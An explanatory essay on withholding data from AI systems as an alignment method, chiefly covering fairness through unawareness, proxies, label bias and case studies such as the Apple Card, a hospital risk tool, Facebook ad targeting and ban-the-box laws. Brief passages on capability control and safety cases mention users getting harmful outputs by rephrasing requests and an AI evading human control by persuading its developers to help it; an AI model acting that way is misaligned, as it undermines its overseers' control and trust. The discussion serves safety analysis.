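# Restricting what data an AI may use as a method of value alignment

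## What does it mean to align an AI by restricting its data?

One way to make an AI system respect a value is to impose an *input restriction*, a rule that keeps certain information from the system in training or in use. For instance, a lender that must not discriminate by sex can leave sex out of the data its model uses to score applicants.

In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. American law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex, and the bank had a programme to keep sex out of its model. The New York State Department of Financial Services checked nearly 400,000 applications using regression analysis, a statistical method for comparing applicants who are alike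 in other recorded respects. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair-lending law. Spouses who complained had typically built up different credit records, and sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage.

Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, a woman typically needed a male co-signer to get credit. Lenders may lawfully use income, assets and credit history, but these still reflect that past, so a model that uses nothing else can pass on old discrimination.

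### Aims, outputs and inputs

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and keeping them open to human control. A value here is something that people ought to promote in the world, such as justice, autonomy or well-being. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) apply the term both to biased algorithms and to future machines that escape their operators' control. They describe biased tools in criminal justice or health care as "social value misalignment", because the tools fail to do what society wants of them. More autonomous systems are harder to align, since they have more ways to act and can find solutions that surprise their designers. Data restrictions are used with both kinds of system. A lender might delete applicants' sex from its data, and a developer worried about biological weapons might remove certain papers from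 a model's training data.

Most alignment research instead tries to shape what a system aims at. Designers can write a moral principle into the system's objective or have the system infer what people value from their behaviour and feedback. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values, relying heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The usual method turns people's preferences between outputs into a reward function, a formula that scores what the model produces, and then trains the model further to get high scores.

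Another approach is to check the AI's outputs. The New York regulator did this with credit decisions, and AI companies do it when they block a chatbot's dangerous answers. Blocking has improved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

Restricting the input is attractive compared with these because a lender can delete a column of data without a theory of justice. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that designers who want to write morality into a machine must either trust their own beliefs, which may be mistaken, or find public principles, which are hard to come by. Deleting a column avoids only part of this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which column to delete and justify the choice to the people it affects.

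The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction for very advanced AI, between controlling what a system can do and selecting what it wants. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) summarises this distinction from the perspective of requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what software must do. It lists "informational containment" as a method of capability control, and describes such methods as much easier to work out with existing engineering practice than methods for selecting motives. A containment rule that is easy to specify may still fail in practice.

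### Where information enters

A modern AI model learns from examples, where older software followed hand-written instructions. Suppose a lender has records of past loans. Each record holds some *variables*, such as income, debt and missed payments, and a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict: repaid or not. The simplest kind of model multiplies each variable by a number, its *weight*, and adds up the results:

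score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debt) + (w₃ × missed payments) + …

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. A program compares the model's predictions with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats. Deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose systems, also adjusts weights, but it arranges them in many layers. In a model for images, early layers may detect edges, and later layers may combine those edges into faces. Engineers don't pick these intermediate features, so it is hard to tell what information the model relies on.

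The first place a restriction can act is on the variables of a decision model. Deleting sex from the lender's table is equivalent to fixing its weight at zero. Training then sets the other weights without it, and any remaining variable that provides the same predictive information will tend to gain weight. Such a variable is a *proxy*, meaning permitted data that carries information about forbidden data. Proxies are the main reason deletion so often works less well than hoped.

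A language model, which has no such table, learns by predicting how an incomplete passage of text continues, over an enormous *corpus*, or body of text. The first and largest stage of this is *pretraining*; *fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller, chosen set. Developers can restrict what the model learns from by *data filtering*, which means removing chosen material from the corpus before training. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) argue for filtering because it removes the material from which a model would learn something dangerous, whereas tests of a finished model come after it has learned it. They also acknowledge that data is hard to control. Copying it costs almost nothing, one developer's use leaves just as much for the next, and a dataset fits on a hard drive, while the computing power for training a leading model needs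 whole data centres that an inspector can find. It is also not always clear what to remove. A developer might want to remove racist text, but a model may need to have seen such text to recognise racism and counter it.

A system also receives information after training. The *context* of a language model is everything it is given to read while it works on a task, including its instructions, the user's question and any documents that a search turns up. An *AI agent*, a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight, also has tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues claims about limits on context and tools that a developer might make in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For example, a developer might claim that the system cannot connect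 to external databases or the internet, that it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment, or that it "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base". The last claim seems to me much bolder than the other two, because an engineer can cut a network connection and confirm that it no longer works, whereas saying that a model cannot deduce something means predicting what it will fail to work out.

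Restricting data has different effects in each of these places. Deleting a variable from the lender's table affects both what the model learns and what it later sees. Filtering a corpus affects only the weights, so a user can still paste the missing text into the context. Closing a database to an agent affects only what the model sees in use, and leaves intact whatever it learned in pretraining.

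### Why withhold it?

People restrict data for different reasons, and the reason settles what would count as success.

Some uses of information seem wrong regardless of their results. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) studied how people judge the inputs of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool's questions cover a defendant's drug use as a juvenile and his family's criminal history. Someone might object to using the first because it is private, and the second because nobody chooses his family. Neither objection depends on how well the answers predict crime. A restriction based on such objections is violated whenever the information influences the decision, directly or indirectly, even if the results are good.

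The same study looked at other properties that do concern results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of surveys in this field, lists among them whether an input sets off a vicious cycle and whether it causes disparities in outcomes. Respondents cared most about relevance, reliability and whether the input causes the outcome, so a good part of what people call unfair may be poor evidence. If a restriction is meant to improve results, its supporters have to show that the results are better than when the AI uses the information. American law reflects both concerns. It distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex, from *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral rule burdens one group more.

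Whether the result seems fair then depends on whom one compares. The New York regulator compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics and found similar outcomes. It also observed that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men. Anyone who wanted the bank to treat applicants with similar credit files similarly could be satisfied with the Apple Card, but removing sex from the data did not make women's and men's credit files more similar.

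A developer who filters out papers on dangerous viruses has a different purpose. There may be nothing wrong with reading the papers, and the filter may make the model's ordinary answers slightly worse. The developer hopes that a system without the knowledge will be less able to do harm, and the test is whether a determined person, or the system itself, can still cause that harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) considered this argument early on. Building a biological weapon requires particular facts, so erasing them could remove the ability. But many ways of evading human control require no special facts. For example, a system might persuade its developers to help it. The paper therefore rated the argument weak to moderate at its strongest, and recommended that developers combine it with other arguments.

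### Older rules against using good information

Legal scholars and philosophers thought about forbidden information long before anyone trained a model. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the idea its most general form. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) analyses a rule as a reason to do what the rule requires, combined with an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (Adams) discusses Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife to decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. The promise does not lower the school fees, but Colin must not consider them, even if they would otherwise have changed his decision, and he may reasonably regret this.

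Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to exclude reasons in this way. Raz held that an exclusionary reason concerns what should motivate a person, but Adams objects that people cannot choose their motives like that. On Adams's own account, exclusion concerns justification. An excluded reason does not count towards a particular kind of choice, much as an American court disqualifies a confession that the police obtained illegally, however believable it is. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, is more sceptical and argues that deliberation never requires such reasons.

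Deleting data avoids the problem of motives, since a model cannot act on a variable it never received, but it can also make bias harder to detect. Colin knows what the schools cost, so he can notice if he is favouring the cheap one, but a lender with no record of its applicants' sex cannot easily find out whether its model is treating women worse.

Courts have long had to choose between hiding information from people and asking them to disregard it. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Courts still exclude some relevant evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Jackson explained why prosecutors may not use a defendant's bad character to show that he is probably guilty. Character is relevant, he wrote, but it is said to "weigh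 too much with the jury". This objection is about results, whereas the objection to an illegally obtained confession can hold even when the confession is true.

Michelson was accused of bribing a federal revenue agent. He called witnesses to testify to his good reputation, which allowed the prosecutor to ask them whether they had heard that he was arrested in 1920. The judge warned the jury three times that the question had a limited purpose, and told them to disregard the arrest except when weighing the character witnesses' testimony. The Supreme Court acknowledged that jurors might have difficulty following such an instruction, but upheld the conviction. A developer who tells a language model to ignore a document in its context is relying on the same kind of instruction, and leaving the document out would be a stricter restriction.

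In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) proposes a famous thought experiment about restricting information. He asks what principles people would agree on behind a *veil of ignorance*, where no one knows his own class, talents or idea of a good life. A man who knew he was rich might argue that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew he was poor, he would probably argue the opposite. Without that knowledge, he cannot tailor the principles to his own case. A credit model that is denied an applicant's sex is only loosely comparable. Rawls's people lack facts about themselves and are choosing general principles, while the model lacks a fact about someone else and is applying a policy. Rawls can also stipulate that his people do not know their place in society, whereas a bank that deletes sex from an applicant's file still has other data that may reveal it.

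Withholding information from an AI system does not change what the system does if it would not have used the information. It may change very little if the remaining data carry the same information, if the system can work out what is missing, or if someone can supply it later.

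## Does removing a protected attribute stop a model from discriminating?

Deleting a protected attribute, such as race or sex, stops a model from using that attribute directly. It usually leaves part of the gap between groups, because the model can still use proxies for the attribute, and it sometimes widens the gap.

The idea that deleting a protected attribute is enough to prevent discrimination is called *fairness through unawareness*. An *aware* model predicts an outcome Y as f(X, A), where A is the protected attribute and X is everything else in a person's record. An *unaware* model predicts Y as f(X). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense as long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". Any function of X alone meets this definition, regardless of what X contains or who benefits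 from the decisions.

The criticism is older than this definition. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discussed "fairness through blindness" in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". It said that deleting the fields for a Facebook user's sex and for whom he is interested in would almost surely fail to hide that he is gay, since an informal study had found that a man's sexual preference can be predicted from those of his male friends. The paper called this problem *redundant encoding*, meaning that the remaining data contain the deleted attribute in another form. Redundant encoding can lead to discrimination without anyone knowing that it exists, but it can also be used deliberately, as in redlining, where lenders limit services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should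 Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) traces unawareness to both of these papers and repeats the objection.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, state the extreme case formally. Suppose that X determines A, so that A = g(X) for some function g. Then

f(X, A) = f(X, g(X)),

and the right-hand side depends on X alone. The best unaware model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the best aware one, provided it is flexible enough to compute g. Lipton and his co-authors think such perfect redundancy is unlikely in practice, but partial redundancy is common.

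### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past customers, 500 in each of two groups. In group 1, 90% live in the north of the city and 80% repaid their loans. In group 2, 90% live in the south and 60% repaid. Within each group, northerners and southerners repaid at the same rate, so knowing where a person lives doesn't help predict repayment if the lender already knows their group.

A model that uses group membership gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.80 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.60. The lender then removes group membership from the data but keeps the district.

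| District | Group 1 | Group 2 | Repaid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 | 360 + 30 = 390 | 0.78 |
| South | 50 | 450 | 40 + 270 = 310 | 0.62 |

The average score in group 1 is now 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.764, and in group 2 it is 0.636. The gap has fallen from 0.20 to 0.128, so almost two thirds of it remains.

Approvals change even less. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.70, the aware model approves all of group 1 and none of group 2. The unaware model approves everyone in the north, which means 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. Both models approve 500 people, but the unaware model rejects the 50 people from group 1 who live in the south and accepts the 50 from group 2 who live in the north. Group 1 repays more often, so defaults rise from 100 to 110.

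A lot depends on the cutoff. At 0.61, the aware model would still approve only group 1, while the unaware model would approve everybody.

The general rule is simple when the groups are of equal size. Let q be the share of people whose district matches their group, here 0.9, and let d be the difference in repayment, here 0.20. The north then scores (2q − 1)d higher than the south. Group 1 also has 2q − 1 more of its members in the north than group 2 has, so the average scores differ by

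(2q − 1) × (2q − 1)d = (2q − 1)²d.

With q = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8² = 0.64. If members of each group were equally likely to live in either district, q would be 0.5 and the gap would disappear. If the city were completely segregated, q would be 1 and deleting the protected attribute would not reduce the gap at all.

A real credit file has many variables. Suppose the lender adds a second one that also matches the group 90% of the time, and whose mismatches are unrelated to those of district. The gap rises from 0.128 to 0.156. A third such variable raises it to 0.180, nine tenths of what it was before the deletion. None of the three variables predicts repayment among people of the same group.

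Kusner and her or his co-authors' law-school data show a partial effect of this kind in real records.

Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades, with and without race and sex as inputs. Removing race and sex raised the typical error slightly, from 0.873 to 0.894. The researchers then fitted a causal model in which race, sex and an unobserved "knowledge" variable determine a student's grades and test scores, and used it to simulate the same students with a different race. Predictions made without race and sex as inputs still changed when the simulated race changed, though less than predictions made with them. Changing sex made little difference to either set of predictions, because sex was only weakly linked to grades and test scores. These results depend on the causal model being correct, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data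 cannot fully confirm such a model.

### Where the deleted weight goes

Statisticians know the mechanism as *omitted-variable bias*. Take a linear model with a single permitted variable X, leaving out constants:

Y = βX + γA + ε

Here β and γ are the weights on X and A, and ε is whatever neither of them explains. Now split A into a part that X predicts and a remainder, A = δX + r, where r is uncorrelated with X. Substituting this into the first equation gives

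Y = (β + γδ)X + (γr + ε).

Nothing in the second bracket is correlated with X, so a model that sees only X gives X the weight β + γδ. The extra γδ is weight that has moved from A to X, in proportion to how well X predicts A. In the lending example, district has no effect of its own (β = 0), group has a weight of 0.20, and δ is 0.8, because 90% of northerners and 10% of southerners belong to group 1. The weight on district becomes 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.78 and 0.62.

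The same algebra tells us what happens to the gap, meaning the average prediction for people with A = 1 minus the average for everyone else. Deleting A reduces it by

γ(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between X and A. For the lender this is 0.20 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072, which takes the gap from 0.20 to 0.128. A strong proxy makes ρ² large and leaves deletion with little effect. The sign of γ matters more. If γ is negative, the aware model was using A to correct for something, and deleting A pushes the gap up.

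In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. People of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that knows only a car's colour will charge that race more, while one that also knows the driver's race can correct for the part of the preference that is unrelated to driving. Suppose the liking for red is X = U + A, where U is aggression and A is race, and accidents equal U. Then Y = X − A, so γ is −1. If U and A vary equally and independently, ρ² is one half, and deleting race creates a gap of half a unit in predicted accidents between groups that have the same accident rate.

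### How blindness can hurt the group it should protect

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a company that screens job applicants using their experience and gender. About a third of the applicants were women, and they had less experience on average than equally suitable men. A model that could use gender put a negative weight on being male, which partly offset the gap in experience. When they deleted gender, women's share of the selected applicants fell from 27% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. They invented the data, so the example shows that deletion can backfire, but not how often it does.

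In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a general argument against blinding algorithms to race. They hold that a decision-maker who cares about equity should want the same predictions as one who does not, and should address equity when using them, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. In their example of college admissions, including race increased both equity and efficiency. To see how, suppose a college has already decided how many students to admit from each group. A model that ranks applicants better within each group then gives the college stronger students without changing those numbers. If test scores mean different things in different groups, the model needs to know each applicant's group to rank everyone well.

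Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the argument to regulation. They conclude that when private firms build the algorithms and may want to discriminate, the best rule is to make firms disclose the algorithms but not to restrict how they train them.

Both arguments depend on how the prediction is used. The college has to want a fairer outcome, and the law has to let it treat applicants differently by group. If a lender applies one cutoff to everyone and has no interest in equity, restoring the attribute would drop its approval rate for group 2 from 10% back to zero. For a regulator facing that lender, unawareness may be a poor rule but still better than no rule.

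Some engineers have tried to get the benefits of both approaches by using the attribute during training to require roughly equal selection rates, then producing a model that works without it. This goes further than deletion because training actively adjusts the model to equalise the groups. Lipton and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by simulating 2,000 job candidates at a company that had always hired on experience alone. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The resulting model nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

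The researchers then took about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, to imitate past bias. The rest of the data in the applications predicted gender only a little better than chance. Even so, the blind method moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, and five of them were women whose files resembled men's. Without correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point below the blind method's.

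### When the records are wrong

In the cases discussed so far, the recorded outcomes have been correct. *Label bias* is error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Deleting an input does not correct this error, because training still rewards the model for reproducing the recorded outcomes.

Both of the lender's groups might really have repaid at 80%, with the bank wrongly recording a quarter of group 2's repaid loans as defaults. Its files would still show 80% and 60%, and the unaware model would still score the north 0.78 and the south 0.62. The remaining gap of 0.128 between the groups' average scores would then come entirely from the bank's recording errors, but the lender couldn't tell this from its table.

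It is possible to say who bears the error. Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with record x repays, the same for both groups, and let f be the share of group 2's repayments that the bank records wrongly. The unaware model learns the score

p(x) × (1 − f × the probability that someone with record x is in group 2).

The more a record looks like group 2, the bigger the deduction. In the south, the deduction is 0.25 × 0.9, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.62. If the data contained no proxies, the deduction would be the same for everyone, and the bank's errors about group 2 would lower group 1's scores too.

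In other settings, the label doesn't measure what people care about. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that uses arrest records to predict crime. Police make more arrests where there are more police, so a person with a clean record may simply not have been caught. Removing race from the data doesn't change the arrest records or remove the neighbourhoods that predict arrests.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how the two problems combine. They used seven datasets on subjects including income, crime, credit and medical images, and compared groups in eight ways. No model received the protected attribute as an input. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. They then measured how often each model recognised people in each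 group whose outcome really was positive, and subtracted the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's.

They measured the strength of the proxies by training another model to guess the protected attribute from the remaining data. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and for neural networks on the two sets of images.

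| Data and groups compared | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime, by ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, by gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
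| Credit risk, by age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

False labels did the most damage where proxies were strong. In the last two rows, even changing every positive label made no statistically significant difference to the gap. In the employment data, the advantaged group's results also got worse, as one would expect when a model cannot link the false labels to one group. To check that proxies were responsible, Ceccon and colleagues took the income and employment data and removed the variables most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time. As the proxies weakened, changing labels had less effect on the gap.

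Unlike a lender, the experiment has a test set without the added errors. A lender that tests its model on its own records will test it against the same mistakes the model was trained on, so the model will look fine. The experiment's test labels may still contain older biases, so the gaps in the table show the effect of the added errors, not the total unfairness of each model.

### The case for leaving the attribute out

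In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, the best recent defence of unawareness, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) accept most of this but reject the assumption that a model with the attribute must be noticeably more accurate. *Model multiplicity* means that many models can fit the same data about equally well while treating people differently. These models can differ most on people whose outcome is close to a coin toss. If a lender rejects someone with a 52% chance of repaying instead of approving her, its chance of being right falls only from 52% to 48%. Reversing many such decisions can change a group's approval rate a great deal with little loss of accuracy.

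Logistic regression can make the problem worse when it includes the attribute. It adds up the weighted variables and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Belonging to a group shifts every member's total by the same amount. Because the curve is steepest in the middle, a shift that lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.90 also lowers one from 0.68 to 0.50. A modest average difference between groups can become a large difference among people near the cutoff.

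Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with models that use New York census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. A model that used education and sex selected men with an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification, but required women to have a master's. It selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. A model that used education alone selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and was almost as accurate (69.9%, against 70.0% for the model that also used sex).

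Their main experiments used much fuller records, covering about 1.7 million people in American data on income, 3.2 million in data on employment, and 69,000 Swiss job-seekers. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss. For each, the researchers trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, with and without the attribute. Leaving it out never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and sometimes improved it. The difference in selection rates between groups fell by 15% to 80%. For race, it fell by around 20%.

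They also used the Swiss data to approximate an Austrian proposal for sorting job-seekers. The Austrian model counted being a woman against an applicant, and people it placed in the highest-risk group would not have been offered expensive training. Its defenders said it reflected real chances in the labour market. In the decision-tree reconstruction, the model that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

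These results undermine the claim that deleting a protected attribute must greatly reduce accuracy, so whoever wants to include the attribute bears the burden of proof. The results do not contradict the hiring simulation, in which deletion removed credit that the aware model had given women. Developers can find out which situation applies by training models with and without the attribute and comparing them, as Höltgen and Oliver recommend. This requires someone to hold data on the attribute, even if the final model never receives it.

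Höltgen and Oliver say that unawareness is not enough to make decisions fair. They did not compare unawareness with separate cutoffs for each group, which did much better than the blind method in the admissions data. They also measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, which can mislead when the record is biased. For example, the lender's files wrongly show defaults in group 2. With a cutoff of 0.70, the aware model matches the files in 60% of cases and the unaware model in 58%, so deleting the attribute appears to lower accuracy by two points. But each model is right 50% of the time when measured against what borrowers actually repaid.

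## What happened when real decisions were made blind?

Organisations that hid an attribute from the software or people making real decisions got mixed results. Some gaps between groups hardly changed, and others widened. Where results improved, somebody had often changed something besides the inputs.

### Algorithms that never received the attribute

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool received a year of insurance claims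 data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race.

The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

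The cause was the label the tool was trained to predict, a patient's costs in the following year, which its makers treated as a measure of medical need. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Any tool that predicted costs accurately would therefore underrate how ill Black patients were.

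To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, all without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted only avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With race still excluded, a new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

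The study compares labels, so it cannot show what effect excluding race had. The effect was probably small, since the cost forecasts were already roughly right for both groups and adding race would have improved them very little. The study does show that a company can fully obey an input restriction and still have a badly biased product, and that the fix may not involve the restricted input at all.

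Facebook's advertising system provides a more direct test, because the company ran the same tool with and without the protected attributes. The tool, Lookalike Audiences, takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. After fair-housing groups sued, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build a separate version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version ignores age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and whom a user is "interested in". Dwork and colleagues had used that last field eight years earlier to illustrate redundant encoding.

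Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records and gave each list to both tools. To compare the resulting audiences by gender, they bought the same advertisement for both and recorded who saw it. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so to compare by race they estimated what share of a large group of known Black or white voters each audience contained.

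| List given to the tool | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among people who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among people who saw the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | Known Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All Black | Known white voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | Known Black voters included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
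| All white | Known white voters included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

Deleting gender therefore made an extremely skewed audience about five percentage points less skewed. The race results are less certain, because the researchers did not know the race of most people in the audiences. When they repeated the race test with 20 separate lists for each group, the skew was slightly smaller in the Special Ad audiences but still present.

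The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The resulting Special Ad audience was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Some bias also entered after the audience was selected. From a single, roughly balanced audience, Facebook showed an advertisement for supermarket jobs to a group that was 72% women, and one for jobs in AI to a group that was 66% men. Restricting the tool that selects the audience does not affect the second algorithm, which decides who within that audience sees the advertisement.

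Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had removed the fields as promised in the settlement, and that the result was what happens in a system with so much other data. In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled another case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. This required Meta to estimate race, which the first settlement had removed from the algorithm. Under targets set in January 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% by the end of that year for 91.7% of the advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

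Medical images have no race field to delete, and radiologists cannot easily tell a patient's race from an X-ray. For *Reading Race* (2021; published in a journal in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the models recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and with 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested them on a collection they had not been trained on. Scores were lower for chest CT scans and mammograms, between 0.80 and 0.96.

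The researchers looked for an obvious proxy for race and didn't find one, so a hospital that wanted to hide race from such a model would not know what to remove. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 at most, and recorded diseases reached only 0.61. The model still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 or higher after the researchers removed information about bone density from the images.

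Models trained for other purposes also picked up information about race. The researchers took a model trained only to detect disease, froze its learned features, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the model's diagnoses depended on race, because a model can carry information that its final layer never uses. But if they did, a radiologist could not tell by checking the same image.

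### Employers who guess at a criminal record

Many American job applications used to include a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" rules make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of these rules. Supporters hoped the rules would help people with records get more interviews and, because Black men are more likely to have a record, also narrow racial gaps in employment.

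In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect there. They varied whether each applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At companies that removed the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

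Employers who couldn't see applicants' criminal records seem to have used racial group as a proxy for them, much as the model in the lending example used district as a proxy for group. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, quote an estimate that 32% of Black men born in 2001 will go to prison at some point, compared with 17% of Hispanic men and 6% of white men. A Black applicant with a clean record could once show it by leaving the box empty. Without the box, an employer might judge him by the average for his group or, as Agan and Starr interpret their results, by an exaggerated idea of that average. White men with records gained the most. Black men with records also gained, while Black men without records were worse off as a result.

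The experiment is strong evidence about callbacks because the researchers controlled what was in the applications. It can't show who would have been hired, because the applicants were fictitious. Doleac and Hansen studied actual employment, using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. They compared changes in places that adopted a rule with changes elsewhere. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. It fell by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men, though the evidence for this was weaker.

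The details suggested that employers were guessing who had a criminal record. The effect on Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, presumably because employers there could not easily skip the whole group, and it was larger when national unemployment was high. Older Black men with little education, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job, so even on these figures the rules did not harm all Black men.

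Later studies have made the employment result look fragile. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and ran the analysis on two government surveys. The Current Population Survey still gave an estimate close to the original. The much larger American Community Survey showed no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain the difference.

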